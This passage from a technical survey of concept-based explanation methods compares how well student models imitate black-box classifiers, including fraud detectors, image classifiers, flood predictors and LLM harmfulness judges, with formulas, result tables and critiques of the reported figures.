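| Student | Fidelity to boosted trees | Concept AUC | Fidelity to neural network | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 93.31% | – | 98.44% | – |
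| Joint | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| Two-stage | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |
| Blocked gradient | 87.20% | 76.28% | 95.26% | 77.58% |

The joint version had the highest fidelity of the three for both teachers but lost one or two points of concept AUC. That loss is uncertain because the concept test was small. Only about 57 of the 506 test transactions would have contained the rarest concept, high-speed ordering. In a separate search over about 400 models, values of $\lambda$ near 0.5 generally gave the best combinations of fidelity and concept AUC.

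Much of the error in imitating the boosted trees had nothing to do with concepts. The joint student's score was off by 0.086 on average, and even the unconstrained network's was off by 0.067. Bento and colleagues suggest that neural networks imitate each other more easily because they tend to learn similar functions. A student with a tree-based label predictor might therefore do better with a boosted-tree teacher, but they did not test one.

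The fidelity figures also cover only the kind of transaction that the earlier system was uncertain about. These cases most need explaining and are probably harder to imitate than routine ones, but the figures do not show how well the student would match the teacher on other transactions.

### DiConStruct and a causal graph of concepts

In ConceptDistil, every concept contributes directly to the score. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) also allows concepts to influence one another. Its student computes its outputs along a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For example, an arrow might run from "good customer history" to "suspicious device", and others from both concepts to the teacher's score.

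A neural network first computes one external variable $u_k$ for each concept, which stands for everything that affects the concept apart from its causes in the graph. Writing $\ell(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the logit of a probability, the structural equation for concept $k$ is

$$\hat c_k=\sigma\Big(b_k+\ell(u_k)+\sum_{j\to k}w_{jk}\,\ell(\hat c_j)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the concepts with an arrow to $k$. The student predicts the teacher's score with the same kind of equation but without an external variable, so everything has to come through the concepts.

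The external variables should be independent of one another. If two of them vary together, the graph is probably missing a common cause. To encourage independence, Moreira and colleagues train a second network to distinguish real lists of external variables from lists made by shuffling each variable separately across examples. If the variables are independent, shuffling makes no difference and the second network can only guess. The full training loss adds this penalty for dependence among the variables to the concept loss and the distillation loss.

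The student explains a decision by computing what the score would have been if a concept had been present or absent. Suppose a customer has a poor history, with a logit of −2 for "good customer history". The weight from history to "suspicious device" is −0.5, and the device's external variable contributes 0.5, so the device's logit is $0.5+1=1.5$. If the score has a bias of −1, a weight of 1 on the device and a weight of −0.3 on the history, the score's logit is $-1+1.5+0.6=1.1$, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 75%.

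Now suppose the history's logit rises to 3, making the history "good". If the device score stays the same, the fraud probability falls to 40%. If the device score also responds to the better history, as the arrow implies, its logit falls to −1 and the fraud probability to 5%. Moreira and colleagues call their attribution the "total concept effect", but the calculation they describe holds all other concept scores fixed, which would give 40% in this example. The attribution would then omit every effect that passes through another concept, and those effects are the main reason to have arrows between concepts.

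The graph can come from experts or from causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from statistical patterns in the data. Moreira and colleagues tested graphs from three such algorithms and a trivial graph in which every concept points only to the score. They also tested global weights, which are the same for every example, and local weights, which vary with the external variables and with the teacher's score, which the student receives as an input.

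One test used the fraud data, with a neural network and a boosted-tree model as teachers. The other used the bird photographs, with a neural network that detects warblers as the teacher. Teacher and student both started from features of a pretrained ResNet-34, which makes imitation easier than when the teacher's design is unknown. The table gives fidelity without the independence penalty, which made little difference. The distilled bottleneck is a joint bottleneck trained on the teacher's scores.

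| Student | Birds | Fraud, neural network | Fraud, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, global weights | 94.3% | 96.6% | 92.0–92.5% |
| DiConStruct, local weights | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4–99.5% |
| Distilled bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% | – |
| Unconstrained | 96.3% | 97.9% | 90.8% |

The local version could do better than an unconstrained network because it had access to the score it was supposed to predict. A later section discusses what its explanations are worth given that access. The global version is a fairer test of the causal graph, and it was not clearly better than the distilled bottleneck. The trivial graph also did about as well as the others, with 93.8% on birds and 96.4% for the neural network on fraud. Fidelity therefore gives no evidence that the arrows between concepts are correct.

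The bird figures are also less impressive than they look. Only 12.6% of the photographs show warblers, so a good detector scores most photographs near zero. If the teacher's average score is close to 12.6%, a student that always outputs zero has a fidelity of about 87%.

The concept scores have a similar problem. In the fraud data, the global student was right about 82.6% of concept values, but because each concept is absent from most transactions, always answering "no" would be right about 81.7% of the time. On birds, concept accuracy was 75.4%, compared with about 66% for always giving the more common answer. The seven bird concepts were a favourable choice, since Moreira and colleagues picked them from 28 for their correlation with the teacher's score. The AUC figures from *ConceptDistil* suggest that similar students can rank fraud transactions by concept considerably better than chance,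 but an analyst who reads the scores as yes or no would learn very little from them.

### How much a separate student saves

Moreira and colleagues argue for a separate student partly because a bottleneck that makes the decisions itself would be less accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their jointly trained bottleneck detected 67.3% of the warblers in the test photographs, compared with 79.1% for the teacher. On the fraud task, it caught 47.5% of fraud cases, compared with 63.4% for the neural network and 68.3% for the boosted trees. A company that keeps using its teacher for decisions avoids this loss of accuracy, even if the student's explanations are poor.

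The loss may be smaller than it appears. On the validation photographs, the bottleneck detected slightly more warblers than the teacher (79.3% against 77.9%). It therefore seems to have done poorly on the test because it failed to generalise from a small dataset, not because using concepts always reduces accuracy by a fixed amount.

The fraud comparison may mix results from different test sets. Moreira and colleagues say they trained and tested their baselines on the uncertain transactions, but their figure for the boosted trees is identical to the one Bento and colleagues measured on the full test set, where a bottleneck caught 60.6% of the fraud. Replacing the boosted trees probably lowers the share of fraud caught by closer to eight percentage points than 21.

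### SurroCBM and concepts that nobody has labelled

Both fraud students depend on analysts to define and label the concepts. In *SurroCBM*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to discover concepts and imitate the teacher at the same time. Their student contains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Each number is a candidate concept.

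The training loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{rebuild}}+\lambda_1 L_D+\lambda_2 L_{\text{simple}}.$$

The first makes the concepts retain enough information to reconstruct the image, the second makes the student match the teacher, and the third rewards statistically independent concepts and small label predictors. One student can imitate several teachers at once. A mask of zeros and ones selects the concepts relevant to each teacher, and a soft decision tree turns them into a prediction. Each node of the tree computes a weighted sum of the concepts and uses it to set the probability of going left or right, so developers can train the tree together with the neural network.

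People name each concept afterwards by changing one number, keeping the others fixed, and looking at how the rebuilt image changes. In the main test, each image contained three handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 5. As one number increased, the third digit changed from 0 to 5 and then to 1, so Pan and colleagues named that concept "third digit". When the teacher classified images by whether the second and third digits were the same, the mask correctly selected those two digits.

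The decoder can also generate new training images. For a given teacher, the program picks values for the relevant concepts and combines them with many random values for the irrelevant ones. It decodes each combination into an image, queries the teacher, and trains the student on the teacher's output. Unlike the generator in *TabKD*, the decoder produces inputs whose concept values are known in advance. Pan and colleagues report the following accuracy for the students.

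| Teacher's task | Concepts selected | Nodes in the tree | Accuracy before generated images | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Second and third digits equal | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

Generated images helped most with the sum, but the student still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. All three digits were available as concepts, so the list was complete in principle, and the errors must come from misread digits or from the tree, which is poorly suited to addition. Pan and colleagues point out that the task has ten possible answers. They also found that the tree for matching digits had unnecessarily split the cases with two 5s into two regions, which they attribute to how its training started.

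They then froze the concepts and trained only a new mask and tree for each of two teachers the student had not imitated before. Accuracy was 92.0% for one and 67.0% for the other. Reusing concepts this way would be convenient for an organisation with many classifiers that work on the same images.

The method probably wouldn't find medical concepts as easily. Digits account for almost all the variation in these images, and each has its own position. A bone spur changes only a few pixels of an X-ray, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the image quite well without using a separate number to represent the spur. If the teacher's predictions depend on spurs, the distillation loss encourages the autoencoder to use one, but nothing ensures that this number will track only spurs.

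### Rules for a language-model judge

In more recent methods, a language model proposes the concepts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. These judges often return only a label, so Gajcin and colleagues ask a second language model for reasons for and against calling the prompt harmful.

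One prompt asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, and the judge wrongly called it harmful. The second model proposed concepts for each verdict, such as "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless. An older method called LIME then identified the words that affected the judge's decision by removing words and recording how the output changed. It selected "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. A third model kept only the concepts that these words supported, which produced an explanation of the form "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context".

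A further procedure groups similar concepts from many prompts, replaces each group with a more general label, and turns the labels into rules. A rule applies when a prompt contains its main concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts. The rules are a kind of student because they can predict the judge's verdict on new prompts.

On seven sets of prompts, the rules matched 71% to 98% of the verdicts of one judge, Granite Guardian, and 57% to 97% of those of another, LlamaGuard. The highest figures are hard to interpret, because when almost every verdict is "harmful", a student can match most of them by always giving that answer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a decision tree based on individual words matched 99% of LlamaGuard's verdicts, slightly more than the rules did. On more varied prompts, the word-based tree sometimes had reasonable accuracy but a very low F1 score,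 a sign that it gave nearly the same answer every time.

Individual words seem to be a poor basis for imitation more generally. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *J-Miner* that rules based on 32 words matched text classifiers' decisions 74.6% of the time on average over five tasks, while a single variable from the classifiers' internal activations matched 80.4%.

Gajcin et al. also asked 18 colleagues to predict a judge's verdict on ten prompts. Those given the concept rules were right 60% of the time and those given the word-based tree 58%, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules. But on the dataset the prompts came from, the rules matched only 74% of one judge's verdicts and 60% of the other's, so even someone who applied them perfectly could not have been expected to do much better than that.

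In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) also train a student to imitate a language model's classifications, but they use whole sentences as concepts. The student explains its answer by pointing to typical sentences, called prototypes. The concepts therefore don't need names, and they say the method works with relatively few training examples. A reader still has to work out what a new text and a prototype have in common.

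### Removing a concept from the input

Another group of methods has no student and edits the teacher's input instead. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, do this for image classifiers. A model that takes images and text lists the concepts in a photograph, a second model finds the pixels that belong to each one, and a third paints over them with a plausible background. If $\tilde x_k$ is the photograph without concept $k$ and $t$ is the teacher's score for the class it originally predicted, the concept's contribution is

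$$t(x)-t(\tilde x_k).$$

In the invented knee example from the first section, this method could reveal that the teacher's grades depend on the clinic's stamp, which could never appear in the explanations of a student whose only concept is "bone spur".

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that uses the classifier's activations, on 15,380 photographs for each of three classifiers. With a ResNet-50, removing OCCAM's most influential concept cut the classifier's confidence by 94% on average, compared with 84% for CE-FAM. Across all removed concepts, the average cut was 47% for OCCAM and 44% for CE-FAM.

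A large drop in confidence does not necessarily make a concept a good explanation, because removing the whole object will usually cause one. For the class "macaw", the most influential concepts included "parrot" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" had little effect. It is uninformative that the classifier needs the macaw to recognize a macaw. The comparison did not adjust for how much of the image each method removed, apart from excluding masks that covered at least 99% of it. The method can remove only things with a location, so it has no obvious way to test a concept such as "narrow joint space".

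Similar methods exist for text and faces. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) removes combinations of meaningful words from a prompt and measures how much the language model's response changes. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain classifiers of celebrity photographs by estimating how likely a change in one concept is to produce a given prediction. They stress that such an explanation holds only in the context it was generated for.

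### What each method needs and returns

None of the methods in the table needs the teacher's activations. *AnyBottle*, by contrast, uses a teacher's outputs to choose concepts but also needs the *AnyBottle* backbone's activations.

| Method | Needs besides the teacher's outputs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptDistil, Bento and colleagues | A list of concepts and some expert labels | Concept probabilities and each concept's share of the score |
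| DiConStruct, Moreira and colleagues | Concept labels and a causal graph; for local weights, the teacher's score at the time of explanation | Concept probabilities, links between concepts, and the effect of changing each one |
| SurroCBM, Pan and colleagues | Unlabelled images, the ability to query the teacher on generated ones, and people to name the concepts | Discovered concepts and a decision tree for each teacher |
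| Concept rules, Gajcin and colleagues | Example texts, several language models, and many queries on edited texts | "Because" and "despite" reasons for each verdict, and general rules |
| OCCAM, Russo and colleagues | Models that list, locate and erase concepts, and a new query for each concept | The drop in the teacher's score when each concept disappears |

The fraud students need the least computation to run once trained, because they produce an explanation in a single pass through a small network. OCCAM runs three large models and queries the teacher again for every concept, which is practical for an audit but probably too slow for a retailer that has to explain thousands of transactions an hour.

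## What becomes possible when the black box's internal activations are available?

A developer who can read a teacher's internal activations can score concepts from the same features the teacher uses, instead of training a separate network on the raw input. In some designs, the developer can also write a corrected concept back into the activations, and the teacher's remaining layers then recompute the answer.

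### Turning a finished network into a bottleneck

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted trained networks without changing their weights. They keep the layers up to the last hidden one, whose activations are $a(x)$, and learn a concept activation vector $v_i$ for each concept from 50 images that show it and 50 that don't. These images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the original training data. The concept score measures how far the activations extend along the vector:

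$$\hat c_i=\frac{a(x)\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

The formula scores each concept separately. If the vectors for "black wings" and "dark body" point in similar directions, a single feature of the image raises both scores.

A sparse linear label predictor $f$ then learns the true labels from these scores. The model therefore borrows the teacher's features but doesn't imitate its decisions. When the concepts are too few for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze $f$ and add a residual term $r$, a second linear predictor that receives all the activations:

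$$\text{output}=f(\hat c)+r(a(x)).$$

The residual is a side channel. Because $f$ doesn't change, the concept weights that a user reads are the same with and without it.

The table shows accuracy for CIFAR and the bird dataset, AUC for the two skin datasets, and mean average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks images) for the dataset of everyday scenes.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
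|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The concept-only models lost 11 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter of the original's advantage over chance on ISIC, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in describing them as comparable to the originals on every dataset except CIFAR-100. The result on HAM10000 is more impressive, because the model used only eight concepts from dermatology.

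With the residual, every model came within about two points of the original. But on CIFAR-100, the residual supplied 16 of the 68 points of accuracy, and nobody can interpret what it contributes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it changes the concept model's answer only when that answer is wrong. This helps accuracy, but the concepts don't explain the answers it corrects.

They also tried using CLIP's text embeddings of ConceptNet phrases as the concept vectors, which requires no example images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy without the residual rose from 52% to 60%. Some of that gain may have come from the increase in the number of concepts, from 170 to 527.

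### Editing the whole model at once

An ordinary intervention corrects one prediction. A user can also edit the weights of a post-hoc bottleneck, which changes its behaviour on every input. Suppose every training photograph of a table also contains a dog, so the model gives "dog" a positive weight for the class "table". The user can set that weight to zero and scale up the remaining positive weights so that the positive weights add up to the same total as before.

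Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this edit on ten such mismatches between training and test photographs. The edit raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%, nearly half the gain from retraining the predictor on photographs from the new setting, which reached 85.9%. When the model included a residual, the edit raised accuracy only from 65.7% to 71.3%, presumably because the residual still contained information about the dog.

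In a further study, 30 machine-learning researchers and practitioners chose which concepts to remove. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and did not know which object was misleading. They took about 34 seconds per model and removed three or four concepts. Average accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. The figures cover only the affected class, so the edits could have caused unmeasured errors on other classes. The edits also change only the new label predictor, so if a company keeps using the original network for decisions, that network still relies on the misleading object.

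### Different rules for different inputs

A single linear predictor applies the same weights to every image. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead divide the images among several small models, called experts. Each expert expresses its decisions as logical rules about concepts that come from the teacher's activations. They call this iterative method "route, interpret and repeat".

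In round $k$, a selector takes an image's concept scores $c$ and computes the probability $\pi_k(c)$ that expert $e_k$ should handle it. The selector and expert train together to match the current network $t_{k-1}$, which in the first round is the original teacher. The loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(t_{k-1}(x),e_k(c)\big)\;\pi_k(c)\prod_{i<k}\big(1-\pi_i(c)\big).$$

The factors after $\ell$ give the probability that the image reaches this expert. If the first selector keeps an image with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.5, the image's weight in the second expert's training is $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. Each expert must also cover a minimum share of the images, because otherwise its selector could keep only a few easy ones.

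Ghosh and colleagues then subtract the expert's output from the network's and retrain the network's last layers to predict the difference on the remaining images. They use the retrained network in the next round. They stop when the experts cover at least 90% of images or when the final network's accuracy on the rest falls below 70%. They needed between three and six experts.

The table gives AUC for the medical tasks and accuracy for the birds and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of animal photographs. The last column shows results from Ghosh and colleagues' own test of a post-hoc bottleneck with a residual.

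| Task and original network | Original | Experts, on images they cover | Share covered | Experts and final network, all images | Post-hoc bottleneck with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AwA2, ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| AwA2, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
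| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On all images, the complete system scored two to five points below the original network, and it scored below the post-hoc bottleneck on six of the seven tasks. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the original's performance, but the experts' scores leave out the images they don't cover, which are mostly hard, while the original's scores include them. The complete system does confine its unreadable part to at most 10% of images, whereas the residual in a post-hoc bottleneck can affect any image.

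Experts can have different rules for the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rule includes a solid belly pattern, another's a multicoloured back, and another's grey legs. If the training used the standard bird labels, which are the same for every image of a species, these differences come from the predicted concept scores and may partly reflect mistakes in them.

Ghosh and colleagues also used the rules to find a shortcut and repair the network. They placed land birds in front of forests and water birds in front of oceans and lakes, then trained a network to tell the two groups apart. It recognised 96% of water birds shown on water but only 67% of those shown on land, and the rule for one of the misclassified birds included "forest". They then fine-tuned the network with added layers that remove information about the background. Experts extracted from the repaired network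 recognised 89% and 91% of the two groups.

The new rules contained no background concepts, but this was inevitable because the method uses only concepts it can detect with at least 70% accuracy, and it could no longer detect backgrounds that well. The similar accuracy on land and water is better evidence that the repair worked. The method found the shortcut only because "forest" was on the concept list.

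### Writing a corrected concept back

In the designs so far, a corrected concept passes through a new label predictor instead of the original network. Using the original network would require activations that match the correction, which poses the difficulty that Koh and colleagues raised about changing one concept alone.

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *AnyCBMs*, train two additional networks and leave the teacher's weights unchanged. One network, $\psi_c$, reads concepts from the activations of a chosen layer. The other, $\psi_y$, turns concepts into activations for a later layer. If $\varphi$ is the part of the teacher between those layers, the detour through the concepts should give the same result:

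$$\psi_y(\psi_c(a))=\varphi(a).$$

When a user corrects a concept, $\psi_y$ computes new activations and the teacher's remaining layers compute the answer from them.

With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, $\psi_y$ can produce at most $2^k$ different sets of activations. Two birds with the same concept values therefore get the same answer, whatever else the teacher detected in the photographs. The equation holds exactly only if the concepts capture everything the later layers receive. In effect, this is an ordinary bottleneck whose label predictor includes the teacher's later layers.

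On the bird images, the converted network had a task AUC of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for the original and 90.0% for a bottleneck trained from scratch. When Dominici and colleagues added noise to the activations and replaced some predicted concepts with true ones, accuracy recovered about as much as in an ordinary bottleneck.

Another experiment tested whether the additional networks could learn from different data. The teacher had learned to classify coloured handwritten digits as odd or even, while the additional networks learned from grey ones. On coloured digits, task accuracy was 98.6%, the same as the teacher's, although concept accuracy was only 90.9%. An ordinary bottleneck trained on grey digits scored 74.4%. The result is useful, but the concept scores may have carried information beyond the named concepts. If the answer depended only on those concepts, errors in predicting them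 should usually have lowered task accuracy.

Instead of rebuilding the activations from concepts, a developer can change the existing ones as little as possible. Laguna and colleagues (2024) ask how to make such corrections possible in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models: How to Make Black Boxes Intervenable?* One can state the problem as an optimisation. Given activations $a$, a probe $q$ that reads concepts from them, and the corrected concept values $c'$, the task is to find

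$$a'=\arg\min_z\;\lVert z-a\rVert^2+\mu\,L_C\big(q(z),c'\big).$$

The first term keeps the new activations close to the old ones, and the second makes the probe's output match the correction, with the weight $\mu$ setting how strictly. The teacher's remaining layers then compute the answer from $a'$, which still contains most of the information that the concepts don't cover.

It is hard to change one concept alone because probes for different concepts can use the same activations. Suppose the activations are $(1,3)$ and the probe for "black wings" adds the two numbers, giving a logit of 4. A user says the wings aren't black, so the developer wants to lower the logit to −2. The smallest change lowers both numbers by 3, to $(-2,0)$. But if the probe for "black tail" uses only the first number, its logit also falls from 1 to −2, although the user said nothing about the tail. Keeping the tail's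 logit at 1 requires changing the activations to $(1,-3)$ instead, which is a change of length 6 rather than about 4.2.

Larger changes to the activations are more likely to produce values that the teacher would never compute from a real image, which may make its answers unreliable. If the probe reads information that the teacher doesn't use, changing the activations doesn't change the answer.

### Concepts that the network has already learned

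A concept list written by people or a language model may include concepts that a network never learned and omit ones it relies on. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues take the concepts from the network instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and discard features that are almost never active, as long as this barely affects the network's predictions. GPT-4.1 then names each remaining feature by comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't activate it.

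De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a guess about what the feature responds to, so they don't use the features as the bottleneck. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each named concept. They then train a new concept layer on these labels and a sparse linear predictor on the true classes. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet.

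Their comparison with other bottlenecks limits the number of contributing concepts (NCC) rather than the number of nonzero weights per class. For each image and class, they multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the products are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is 3. The NCC is the average of these counts over all images and classes. With seven classes and a limit of five nonzero weights per class, a model could use at most 35 concepts. A limit on the NCC allows more, as long as few concepts contribute to each decision on average.

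The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5. The VLG-CBM figures come from a version that labels every concept on all images, which avoids the leak from class-specific labelling described earlier.

| Dataset | Original network | Label-free model | Discover-then-Name | VLG-CBM | Concepts from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 58.1% | 48.1% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 43.9% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
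| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 60.2% | – | 72.2% |

The bottleneck built from the network's own concepts performed best on every dataset, though it was still three to seven points less accurate than the original network. The comparison with Discover-then-Name is less informative than the others because that method works only with CLIP and so used a different backbone.

The new layer also predicted its concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 90% on birds and 81% on skin lesions, against 62% and 73% for VLG-CBM. But each method had its own concepts and machine-made labels, so these figures show that the concepts could be learned, but not that their names were right. For one class of skin lesion, some names referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting that marked the relevant part of the image.

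Leakage remained a problem. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words, accuracy dropped clearly at an NCC of 3 to 5 but hardly at all at 10 or more. The concept names therefore matter only when explanations are very short. The method uses an average of five concepts per prediction, and a difficult image can use more, although an Engineers Ireland article reports five as the limit. In the same article, De Santis acknowledges that black-box models still perform better.

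*Concepts from Representations* (2026) similarly extracts features from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder and uses a language model to name them. It then has a language model rate the candidate concepts and drops those with low ratings, including ones that describe the background. This filtering makes sense if the new model will replace the old one, but it would be a mistake when explaining the old model, because the explanation would omit the background even if the old model relies on it.

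### Adding concepts where the student fails

The 2,648 concepts for ImageNet are too many for a person to check. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues start with a large pool of unnamed features and use a teacher to choose a much smaller set. The teacher is a small neural network that classifies images from the activations of a frozen backbone. The pool comes from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, trained on the activations for individual image patches. They fine-tune the autoencoder for each task so that the teacher gives nearly the same output on the reconstructed activations as on the originals. A concept's score for an image is its highest activation in any patch.

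The method adds one concept per round. Let $Y_T$ hold the teacher's outputs for all the images, and let $\hat C_S$ hold the scores of the concepts chosen so far, plus a constant column. Least squares finds the weights $\hat W$ that best reproduce the outputs, and the residual is the part that they fail to reproduce:

$$R=Y_T-\hat C_S\hat W.$$

Next, the method takes the images with the largest residuals (200 in the vision experiments) and compares which patches influence the teacher and the student. It calls a patch a blind spot if it influences the teacher but not the student. Concepts that are strongly active in the blind spots of several images become candidates. If $c_j$ lists candidate $j$'s scores on all images, the method adds the candidate with the highest value of

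$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose there are three images and one output, and the residual is $(2,-1,-1)$. The student's output is 2 too low on the first image and 1 too high on each of the others. A concept active only on the first image, with scores $(1,0,0)$, gets $2/1=2$. A concept with scores $(0,1,1)$ gets $|-1-1|/\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the method adds the first concept.

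In this small example, either concept would remove the whole residual once the constant had adjusted, because one is active exactly when the other isn't. The score breaks the tie in favour of the concept that is active on fewer images. That seems sensible, since a user can more easily understand "this image has a toothed chain" than a concept that means "everything else".

After each round, the student trains again on the enlarged set. The search stops when the student's validation accuracy is within 0.1 points of the teacher's, when no useful candidate remains, or when further rounds stop helping.

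The final predictor then learns, through nested dropout, to work with any number of concepts. Each training step picks a random cutoff in the order in which the concepts were discovered and sets every later concept to zero. The finished model can add concepts one at a time and stop once it is confident. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear.

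In the last step, an automated agent looks at a concept's top images, edits images to test its guesses, and proposes a name. This takes too many resources for thousands of features but is feasible for a few dozen. The agent still makes mistakes. For example, it named one concept after a petrol-station fuel nozzle, although several of that concept's top images seem to show a chainsaw handle.

The table gives the results for images. The accuracy gap is the student's balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, minus the teacher's. The last two columns show the results when the method picked concepts at random.

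| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy gap (points) | Concepts, random choice | Gap, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 easy classes) | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 kinds of machine | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

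Stammer and colleagues say that the student matches or exceeds the teacher, which is roughly right, although the student was less accurate on three of the six datasets. Except on skin lesions, choosing concepts at random gave almost the same accuracy with more concepts, so the main benefit of careful selection is a shorter list. On skin lesions, careful selection and fine-tuning the autoencoder were both essential to accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the gap was −12.4 points. Even with both, the student needed 447 concepts, far too many for a dermatologist to review casually.

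The method also worked on text. With a teacher trained on a language model's activations, 94 concepts were enough to sort news articles by topic with accuracy 0.2 points below the teacher's. For sentences from medical abstracts, 100 concepts matched the teacher almost exactly.

The teacher guides which concepts the method selects, but the final predictor trains on the true labels, so the result is more a new classifier than an account of the teacher. In another experiment on the medical sentences, the teacher was a small language model that named each sentence's role directly, with a balanced accuracy of only about 28%. The student reached 44% with 23 concepts. A student that much more accurate must disagree with its teacher on many sentences, and its concepts can't explain the teacher's decisions on them. Even when the two have similar accuracy, they may make different mistakes.

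### Using both the activations and the outputs

A student model built to explain its teacher can train on the teacher's outputs and also extract concepts from the teacher's activations. Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, did this for a network that predicts daily river flow in 5,203 basins around the world. The network takes a year of weather data and fixed properties of the basin, such as its slope and vegetation. Levinkopf and colleagues explain the network's predictions only for the 10% of days with the highest flow.

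Nobody had labelled concepts for these floods, so the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. They summarised the contributions over seven periods, from the last three days to the previous six months or more, and grouped floods with similar patterns. The groups therefore reflect what influenced the network and not the weather alone. The same storm can cause a flood over hard ground but not over sandy soil. The researchers found six groups and gave them provisional names, such as "delayed snowmelt" and "convective flash flood", which a hydrologist checked against samples from each group.

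The student's first part reads the network's 256 internal activations and outputs six probabilities $p$, one for each group. Its second part computes the flow as

$$\hat y=W(s)\cdot p+b(s),$$

where the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ depend on the basin's fixed properties $s$. Snowmelt can therefore add more to the flow in a steep, rocky basin than in a flat one. This part trains on the network's predictions, not on measured flow.

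Levinkopf and colleagues measure fidelity with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the basin's average. On later years not used to train the student, the median across basins was 0.70. With the same weights for every basin, the median was only 0.25. They also report that the student beat a "black box" that scored 0.60, but this was another student with the same six concepts and basin properties, not the original network.

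A basin's fixed properties can't explain why one flood there was larger than another, so the six probabilities must contain much of that information. They may also contain information beyond the type of flood. If the student is more certain of a "flash flood" when more rain has fallen, the probability also indicates the amount of rain. With hard concepts, where each flood belongs to exactly one group, the student could predict only six different flows for any basin. Its fidelity therefore probably depends on the soft probabilities, and the concept names alone would explain less of the network's behaviour than the score of 0.70 suggests.

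Atienza, Bresson and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting the Black Box*, add a direct link between the student's internal values and the teacher's. Their student starts from CLIP's scores for a list of concepts and combines them in small groups. Within a group, $u_i$ is the score of concept $i$, and the combined value is

$$\sum_i a_iu_i+\sum_{i<j}b_{ij}\min(u_i,u_j)+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\max(u_i,u_j).$$

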